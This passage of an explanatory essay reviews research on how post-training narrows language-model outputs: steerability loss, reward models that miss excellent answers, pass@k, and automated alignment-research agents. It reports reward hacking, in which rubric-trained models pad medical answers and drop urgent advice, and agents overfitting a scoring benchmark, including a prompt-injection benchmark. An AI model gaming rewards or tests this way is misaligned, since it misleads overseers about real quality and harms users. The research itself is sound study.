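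In October 2026, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested both abilities in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used everyday dilemmas in which two opposing values lead to different but reasonable choices, such as putting personal freedom or the group first. The dilemmas covered six pairs of values, and for each pair the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each value. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

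The models quickly adopted the side they were trained on as their default. Under SFT, they chose it on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the training data. This included questions about work and family, two areas left out of training.

As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. With DPO and RLHF, they lost more of this ability when the KL penalty was weaker. The models were trained only on multiple-choice questions, but the loss also appeared later in their free-form answers. Some models that could no longer pick the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

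A model might fail this test because it won't take the other side or because it can't tell which answer belongs to that side. To distinguish the two, the researchers asked the models to identify the answer that expressed a given value. On most questions where steering failed, the model couldn't identify the right answer either. Outright refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures.

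The loss was reversible. The researchers took the final Llama models, which could hardly be steered, and briefly trained them to identify which answer expressed which value. Success at both identifying and following the requested value rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their default views. But the identification and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that kind of prompt.

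The experiment shows that one-sided training can damage steerability, but it doesn't measure how much steerability ordinary assistants have lost. The researchers trained each model toward a single side, whereas developers combine many kinds of data and goals. Most runs also treated the preference for that side as unanimous, though real raters seldom all agree.

In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) studied models that had been through ordinary tuning. They used ten open models to simulate groups of people and compared these with real groups. In one task, participants chose the colour they most associated with a word. In the other, they judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

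Real people differed from one another more than the simulated people did in nearly every comparison. Preference-tuned models mostly showed no more variety than versions without that tuning, although Gemma models did in some colour tests. Only a few of the models without preference tuning matched people on the similarity task, so preference fine-tuning was not the only cause of the gap.

Telling a model to answer as a particular person should increase the variety of its answers if users can steer it. In a test of colour associations, this increased variety less than adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt. But colour associations are very different from political or moral views, and scrambled text can produce variety without representing anyone's opinion.

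A narrow default is not necessarily a problem. Most users want one good answer, and choosing a viewpoint at random would often give them the wrong one. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes containing animal products by default. That default is reasonable if the assistant switches to vegan recipes once it learns the user is vegan. If training has damaged its ability to switch, it will serve vegans badly no matter how often they explain what they want.

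Steering a model also helps only users who know what to ask for. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't ask the admissions chatbot about it. The default answer matters most for that student, and the majority's preferences have shaped it.

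## Can raters and reward models recognise an excellent answer?

Preference fine-tuning can favour an excellent answer over a good one only if the excellent one gets a higher reward. To test directly whether tuning loses the best answers, researchers would have to sample many answers to the same prompts before and after tuning and have experts look for the best in each set. Most studies instead examine whether the people and reward models that steer training score the better answer higher in the first place.

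### Trained readers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared fiction and literary non-fiction by expert writers and by AI. The experts, 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes, imitated 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a summary of what the excerpt should contain.

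The researchers paired each human excerpt with an AI excerpt imitating the same author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the pairs without seeing who had written what. No writer judged their own work.

The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing (odds ratio 0.13 for writing quality), while the general readers leaned toward the AI's (1.82). A ratio below 1 favours the human text. These ratios look more extreme than the votes because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ratio of AI wins to human wins. The table gives the share of votes for the AI text in brackets.

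| Condition and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did about the quality of the prompted models' excerpts. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If both options are equally popular overall, two trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%, compared with 50% by chance.

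The researchers then used SFT to train GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups of readers now preferred the AI text. It was preferred for quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and agreement among the trained readers (kappa) rose to 0.67. An AI detector flagged 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. Clichés had accounted for part of the trained readers' dislike of detectable text, but they had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

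This is evidence against the strongest version of the third claim. GPT-4o had already been tuned as an assistant, but SFT on one writer's books was enough for it to produce excerpts that experts preferred to their peers' work, whatever the earlier tuning had suppressed. However, the SFT may have taught the model something new instead of recovering a lost ability. The study also includes no base model, so we can't conclude from it that preference fine-tuning caused the clichés. And the human competitors were imitating someone else's voice for $75 an excerpt, so the result doesn't show that the model can beat the original authors.

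In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a companion study with the same 28 trained readers and 131 lay judges. By majority verdict, the human text beat prompted models in 82.7% of pairs among the trained readers and 44.0% among the lay judges, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. Against the fine-tuned model, the gap was 6.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

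Majority verdicts exaggerate a group's leaning. If three readers each independently prefer the human text 73% of the time, their majority prefers it 82% of the time. After fine-tuning, the larger sample of general readers in the 2025 study still clearly favoured the AI text more than the trained readers did, giving it 70% of their votes compared with 58%. So the gap between the groups shrank a great deal but probably didn't close.

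When explaining their choices, lay judges often praised writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. One objected to the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, and marked excerpts down for explaining too much. But one trained reader, after learning that a preferred excerpt was AI-generated, worried about having chosen the more readable text over the more unusual one. Zhang and colleagues' proposed typicality bias is also based on a preference for text that is easy to process.

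### What a reward model learns from these readers

When agreement is low, one rater's vote is a poor guide to another's opinion. The Spearman-Brown formula is a standard way to estimate how reliability grows with the number of judges. It implies that, at a kappa of 0.08, the average judgment of eight general readers would be about as consistent as the judgment of one trained reader. A developer who collects one or two lay judgments per pair therefore trains the reward model mostly on differences between individuals, with only a weak signal of what they agree on.

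More votes would solve that problem but not the disagreement between the groups. Averaging many lay judgments gives a better estimate of what lay readers prefer on average, and here they preferred the text the experts liked less. If all 544 readers had one vote each, the prompted models' text would win about 56% of the time, almost the same as among general readers alone. The trained readers' votes would have little effect on the result unless the developer gave them extra weight.

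Preference fine-tuning can then amplify this weak preference, as it did with the 60 to 40 split. At β = 0.1, if one of two equally likely styles is preferred 57% of the time, its share of outputs rises from 50% to about 95%.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tested whether existing reward models can tell creative writing from competent writing. Eleven annotators experienced in evaluating creative work scored AI-written texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and fit to publish and 2 meant well made but predictable. The researchers removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and kept 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

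Four ordinary reward models chose the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the paper, reward models reach 95% on an established test that emphasises unsafe content, factual mistakes and ignored instructions. The researchers conclude that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors.

The result is probably broadly right, but the average across the four models is not very reliable. One model was built for mathematics, and two have identical published English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best of the four reached 62.6% in English. The paper also highlights the 81.8% accuracy that the best of three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging reached, only in English. The other two scored 57% and 63%.

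*LitBench* (2025) found that reward models can learn to judge stories from comparisons of stories, and that they then do better than general language models used as judges without such training. Written reasoning lowered the judges' accuracy to 72% in that study, so it isn't clear that reasoning is the remedy. The two benchmarks also measure different things. *LitBench* measures quality by readers' upvotes on Reddit, so a model that does well on it has learned what is popular there, which may not be what trained annotators consider original.

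### Why mistakes about the best answers cost the most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward model needs to distinguish excellent answers from good ones, even if it reliably rejects bad ones, because training concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards.

The argument starts from the exact solution of the training objective, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Let an answer's true quality be its rank among the reference model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the reward model uses the same scale but puts some answers in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of the answer with reward u, the tuned model's average quality is

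∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards receives 63% of the tuned model's probability, and the entire bottom half receives less than 1%. Mistakes in the bottom half therefore hardly matter.

Suppose one reward model ranks answers correctly except that it reverses the order within the worse half, and another reverses the order within the better half instead. Both put 75% of random pairs in the right order, so an ordinary accuracy test couldn't tell them apart. The table applies the formula to show how often the tuned model's answer would beat a random answer from the reference model.

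| β | Perfect reward model | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

When the reward model ranks the better half of answers in reverse order, training helps at first because the model learns to avoid bad answers. As β falls further, the trained model converges on the answer that the reward model ranks highest, which is the reference model's median answer. A reward model that distinguishes bad answers from good ones, but not good from excellent, can therefore pull outputs toward the literal median.

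The theory assumes that answers of equal quality get equal rewards, but an actual reward model may give a higher reward to the longer of two equally good answers. The theory also assumes that training reaches the optimum.

The researchers tested the idea with rubric rewards, the weighted checklists described earlier. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers and added or revised criteria to capture what distinguished them. For some rubrics it compared "good" answers from a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and for others "great" answers from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last version used great answers from a wider range of models.

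Reinforcement learning on each set of rubrics produced a different version of Qwen3-8B-Base. The first three columns of figures show how often GPT-4.1 preferred that version's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger finished model. The last two show how often the rubrics and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer in a pair, one for pairs from Qwen3-8B and the other for pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base. Ties count as errors.

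| Rubrics | General | Health | Finance | Accuracy, finished model's answers | Accuracy, base model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

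Refining the rubrics with pairs of great answers helped more than using pairs of good ones, mainly by improving accuracy on the finished model's answers. In one medical case, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent brain imaging, which only one of them met. The refined rubrics also held up better in long training runs, where models trained on the initial rubrics improved early and then got worse.

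GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers used the same model for both to avoid a mismatch between rubric writer and judge, so the win rates show how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's own preferences. Scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians, are more independent evidence. They rose from 0.30 with the initial rubrics to 0.35 with the last version. Even the best rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference on fewer than half of the pairs from the finished model, although some of the rest were ties.

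Recognising the best answer may not be enough either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that training can stall on a mediocre answer even when every reward is correct. This happens when the feedback loop described earlier favours common answers over better ones, because an answer's score inside the network grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

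Suppose an excellent answer gets a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer gets 0.8 and starts at 30%, and many bad answers get −1 and share the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44. The excellent answer's score grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, which is 26 times as fast. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, the excellent one becomes rarer and so receives even less reinforcement. If the excellent answer is rare enough at the start, training can take arbitrarily long to favour it. Giving the mediocre answer a falsely low reward would avoid this delay, which is why the paper calls some errors beneficial.

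The proof assumes a single prompt, exact calculations and no KL penalty. In a related experiment, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, in the same response. When one constraint was much easier for the model, giving partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. In other cases partial credit worked better.

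They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and judged quality with another reward model. A reward model's accuracy at ranking answers was only weakly related to how much the language model improved. Even when they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors unlikely to do harm, its correlations with improvement were below 0.4, and some were negative. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training with a reward model will produce excellent answers.

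### Checklists that reward adding more

Rubrics can make experts' standards explicit, but it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or the absence of something unwanted carried 8.6%.

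The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics, using a fairly accurate model to check each criterion. After training, answers satisfied 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, weighted by importance, up from 27.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The additional errors seem to come mostly from the extra claims, since satisfying more inclusion criteria was almost uncorrelated with the proportion of claims that were wrong.

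Three leading models then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when not given it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

A weaker checking model made things worse because it gave answers credit for criteria they only partly met. The study used only language models as judges and one training run per configuration, and it found only a correlation between the balance of criteria and the decline.

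*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the problem to developers combining the criteria in a weighted sum, which lets an answer miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with minor advice. The researchers demonstrated this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

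They then trained Qwen3-4B on the summed reward and scored its answers on coverage of detailed criteria and on physicians' criteria not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

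Shortening the answers by 42% didn't solve the problem, leaving the physicians' score at 27.1. Giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met, without rewording the criteria, raised the score to 34.9, and asking the judge for one overall score raised it to 36.7. These gains show that summing causes part of the damage, but all the versions remained far below the untrained model. The researchers' method, which also adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8.

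Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, kept the weighted sum but combined it with a penalty for padding and errors. They call the sum recall, and define precision as the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward is a weighted version of

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32 on this formula, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. With the ordinary rubric reward, a judge model preferred the trained model to the untrained one in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical prompts. The new reward raised that figure to 68.0%, at a similar level of recall. This large improvement shows that training no longer made the answers worse. It doesn't show that they became excellent, because they were compared with the original answers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

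### Whose standard should count?

Evidence about expert taste in fiction may not apply to other fields. The trained readers came from similar programmes, so their agreement may partly reflect what those programmes teach. In medicine, experts who judge an answer wrong are considering facts and consequences as well as taste. In programming, people can run tests to find out whether code works, without relying on a rater's judgment.

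The rubric studies also suggest that failures differ by field. On a common set of tests in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training lowered the appropriateness of answers by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. A developer therefore can't assume that experts will dislike AI answers in other fields because they dislike AI fiction, or that medical answers are safe because writing has improved.

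A second objection is that lay preference is the right target for a product made for lay people. If lay readers enjoy a story more, it is hard to call them mistaken. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that these readers represent the book-buying public better than creative-writing graduates do. They also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

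This argument is convincing when readers can judge whether they got what they came for, as someone who wants an enjoyable story can. But a parent who asks what to do about a baby's fever may not be able to tell that a long, fluent answer has left out the urgent part, and so may prefer an answer that doesn't serve them well.

Even for fiction, few readers' preferences are close to the average. General readers hardly agreed with one another, and about 43% of their votes on quality favoured the human text over the prompted models' text. A model tuned to their average choice would write in much the same style for all of them, including those who would have preferred the style of the human text.

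## Does the narrowing limit AI as a research assistant?

Research can reward variance because a researcher can try a hundred ideas, discard 99 and publish the one that worked, whereas someone who asks an assistant for one story gets only that story. The failures take time and money, but they don't make the success less valuable. A model with good but similar ideas may therefore be less useful for research than an erratic one.

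Suppose two models propose research ideas whose quality follows a normal distribution. Model A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model B, which stands for the tuned model, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If a researcher draws n ideas and keeps the best, its expected quality is

mean + standard deviation × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. B is better for a single draw. With 16 draws, A's best idea has an expected quality of 1.77 and B's has 1 + 0.3 × 1.77, or 1.53. A moves ahead at nine draws, where m(n) first exceeds 1/0.7.

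This holds only if someone can pick out the best idea. Suppose a judge sees each idea's quality plus a random error with standard deviation s, and the researcher keeps the idea with the highest score. If σ is the model's own standard deviation, the expected quality of the chosen idea is

mean + σ × m(n) × σ / √(σ² + s²)

| Ideas drawn | Perfect judge: A | B | s = 1: A | B | s = 3: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
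| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 0.79 | 1.07 |

With the worst judge, A needs more than 2,000 draws to overtake B. Whether narrowing harms research therefore depends on how much variety a model has lost, how many ideas a researcher can test, and how well the test identifies the best ones.

### Are models' research ideas too similar?

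In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates, and later batches contained fewer and fewer new ones.

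The true share of distinct ideas may be higher, because different ideas can score above 0.8, as the metaphors about time showed. The study also has no human comparison, since nobody asked researchers for 4,000 ideas on one topic.

Despite the repetition, expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated the agent's top-ranked ideas as more novel than ideas from 49 researchers, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. But this compared the agent's selected best with the researchers' ordinary work. Most of the researchers had come up with their ideas on the spot, and on average they placed them in the top 43% of their past ideas.

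The reviewers were also poor judges by the measure in the table above. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on which ideas were among the best or worst, compared with 50% by chance. If scores are normally distributed, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.12, close to the 0.1 that two judges with s = 3 would have on A's ideas. The best model judge matched the reviewers 53% of the time.

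In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either a person or the agent. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

| Source of idea | Overall score before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (19 ideas) | 4.60 | 3.97 |
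| AI agent (24 ideas) | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. In most cases, scores before execution only weakly predicted scores afterwards. Part of the fall may come from selection, since choosing among thousands of ideas by how they read favours those that look better than they are.

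Newer models still concentrate on certain kinds of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science and collected four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of these earlier works to nine models and asked for a new idea. Another model then classified the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the method they proposed.

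Only 12.1% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 23 to 39% of the models' ideas. People more often replaced a faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had confused. When two of the models were allowed to reason before answering, their ideas became even narrower. For one of the two, Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas meant to connect separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71%.

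Some of this gap comes from the comparison. The human ideas came from thousands of research teams and had survived experiments and peer review, while each model answered immediately. The prompt also asked for gaps across the papers provided, which invites ideas that connect them, though the researchers report similar results with other wordings. Ideas can also be good even if their range is narrow. The model that classified the ideas rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more precise than the human papers at identifying specific problems.

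None of these studies compares a model before and after preference fine-tuning, so they show that finished assistants produce a narrow range of research ideas but don't show which stage of training narrowed it.

### Do base models win with enough attempts?

Pass@k can show whether a model has lost some of its rarer solutions during training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, so neither SFT nor rater preferences could affect the result.

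The trained models solved more problems than the base models on the first attempt. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set. Training raises that chance to 90% on four fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

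| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

A model given many attempts might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution used correct reasoning throughout.

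A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that this limit comes from the standard training procedure, not from reinforcement learning in general. If a model never samples a correct answer to a problem, training has nothing to reinforce, so it has the least effect on the problems where the model most needs to learn something new. According to the paper, a curriculum that controls which problems the model meets during training can extend its reasoning beyond that of its base model.

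Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether reinforcement learning is needed. If it mainly makes likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect. They raised the base model's probabilities for whole answers to a power, as the exponent γ did in the model of typicality bias. Calculating these probabilities for every possible answer is impossible, so their algorithm repeatedly proposes a revised answer and accepts or rejects it according to its probability under the base model.

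This method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the first attempt and sometimes beat it. With many attempts, it solved more problems than either the trained model or the base model with ordinary sampling. A model can therefore become more reliable without losing its rarer solutions, at least on these tasks. The result also suggests that reinforcement learning reduces variety more than sharpening alone does, perhaps through the feedback loop that favours answers the model already samples often.

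### Training a model on the results of its own ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in model-generated research ideas in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built a system that turned a model's written ideas into code, ran the experiments and returned the results. They used the results as the reward for training Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas.

One task was to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics. Over 40 rounds of training, the ideas' average accuracy rose from 25% to 34%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. On the other task, speeding up the training of a small language model, the ideas became repetitive. The number that were versions of the same two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end.

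Si and colleagues suggest that complicated ideas more often failed to run and so received no reward. Training therefore favoured simple ideas that worked every time. As with model B, the mean rose, but here the best result did not improve, even though the reward came from actual experiments.

The researchers got much better results without changing the models' weights. They used evolutionary search, in which they showed a model its earlier ideas and results, then asked it for variants of the successful ideas and for ideas unlike those it had tried. On the mathematics task, this raised accuracy from the baseline's 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

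Search also did much better than drawing the same number of independent ideas and keeping the best. The example with models A and B assumes independent draws, but a model that learns from each result can improve its next idea, so its first batch doesn't determine how good its ideas can get. Still, of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving.

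### Agents that outperformed human researchers

In April 2026, a team working with Anthropic let nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do alignment research largely on their own (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The copies worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's judgments. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have by learning from correct answers.

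Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code.

The team expected near-identical ideas and tried to prevent them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion in its prompt for where to start. One suggestion was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to consider giving some training examples more weight.

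Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. They made much less progress, although their final score was still almost three times the human score. The narrowing therefore reduced progress, but adding a line or two to each prompt prevented much of the loss. The evidence comes from a single team of nine agents in each condition, so chance may explain part of the difference.

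More detailed instructions didn't work as well. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of those ideas again involved self-training, and the agents performed much worse.

The score of 0.97 also overstates how useful the methods would be elsewhere. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt to the test. On new data, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it found no significant improvement.

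A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

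For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on each of the seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reports that the agents' methods for addressing deception closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20%.

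The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. But it reasonably reflects how best-of-n works in practice. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so the same budget pays for many more attempts by agents.

### Did the agents' similar ideas hold them back?

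The August agents were repetitive too. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

To find out whether more variety would help, the researchers ran a separate test on jailbreaks. They gave some teams five different human ideas to start from, one per agent, gave other teams a single shared human idea, and gave the rest none. They sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured the entropy of the distribution in bits. Raising 2 to that number gives the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy.

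Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, or nearly four families, compared with 1.5 bits for teams that shared a single idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or little more than one family. The extra variety didn't improve the results, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

This seems to contradict the April experiment, where different starting points helped a great deal. But the two experiments used different problems, and April's agents got vague directions while August's got complete methods. The timing of the convergence may also matter, because agents that settle on one approach after seeing what works are using evidence that they may never collect if they all begin with the approach most familiar to them.

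Another test suggests that agents can produce less familiar methods when required to. For sycophancy and power seeking, the researchers let an agent train a model only if a judge model rated its proposed method as surprising enough. Model judges rated the winning methods as more novel than both the agents' usual winners and the human ideas. On the benchmarks, they matched or beat the usual methods. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the unusual method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

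### Original proofs

The strongest evidence that current models can be original comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, or at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

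Other results contradicted what specialists expected. Many thought the best method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices would need roughly n² steps, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI proof that put the exponent at exactly 9/4. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, needs exponential time. Researchers had based many other results on this hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that Lean had checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

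These results show that current AI systems can return atypical answers, but not that training preserved all of the base models' originality. Showing that would require comparing the models before and after training. We also can't tell from a successful proof how many attempts failed before it. This hardly matters in mathematics, because Lean can automatically reject a thousand bad proofs and one good proof is enough.

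### Which parts of alignment research have a reliable check?

Some research tasks have a test that can pick out a good result from hundreds of attempts, while others depend on judgment about what is important or convincing, which researchers call taste. Alignment research includes both kinds of task. Much of the disagreement about AI research assistants comes from treating research as one activity.

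| Task | How to recognise a good result |
|---|---|
| Proving that an algorithm has a certain property | A proof checker |
| Improving weak-to-strong training where the correct answers are known | Scores on new data |
| Reducing a known failure, such as sycophancy | Several benchmarks, plus tests the agents haven't seen |
| Designing a benchmark for a new failure | Partly by experiment, partly by judging whether it measures the right thing |
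| Choosing which risks to study | Judgment, sometimes confirmed only years later |
| Arguing that a safety plan would work for models far more capable than today's | Judgment of the argument |

For the first three tasks, narrowing is mostly an efficiency problem, because developers can run more agents, give them different starting points and discard the failures. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste at all, or just diversity. In their experiment, elegant-sounding methods could do worse than simple ones, so testing many ideas might replace the ability to predict which will work.

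That argument depends on having a test that is easy to run and correct. In the August experiments, one team of agents worked on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and used a single benchmark that turned out to be a poor test of the problem. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. More attempts would only have found better ways to score well on the first benchmark.

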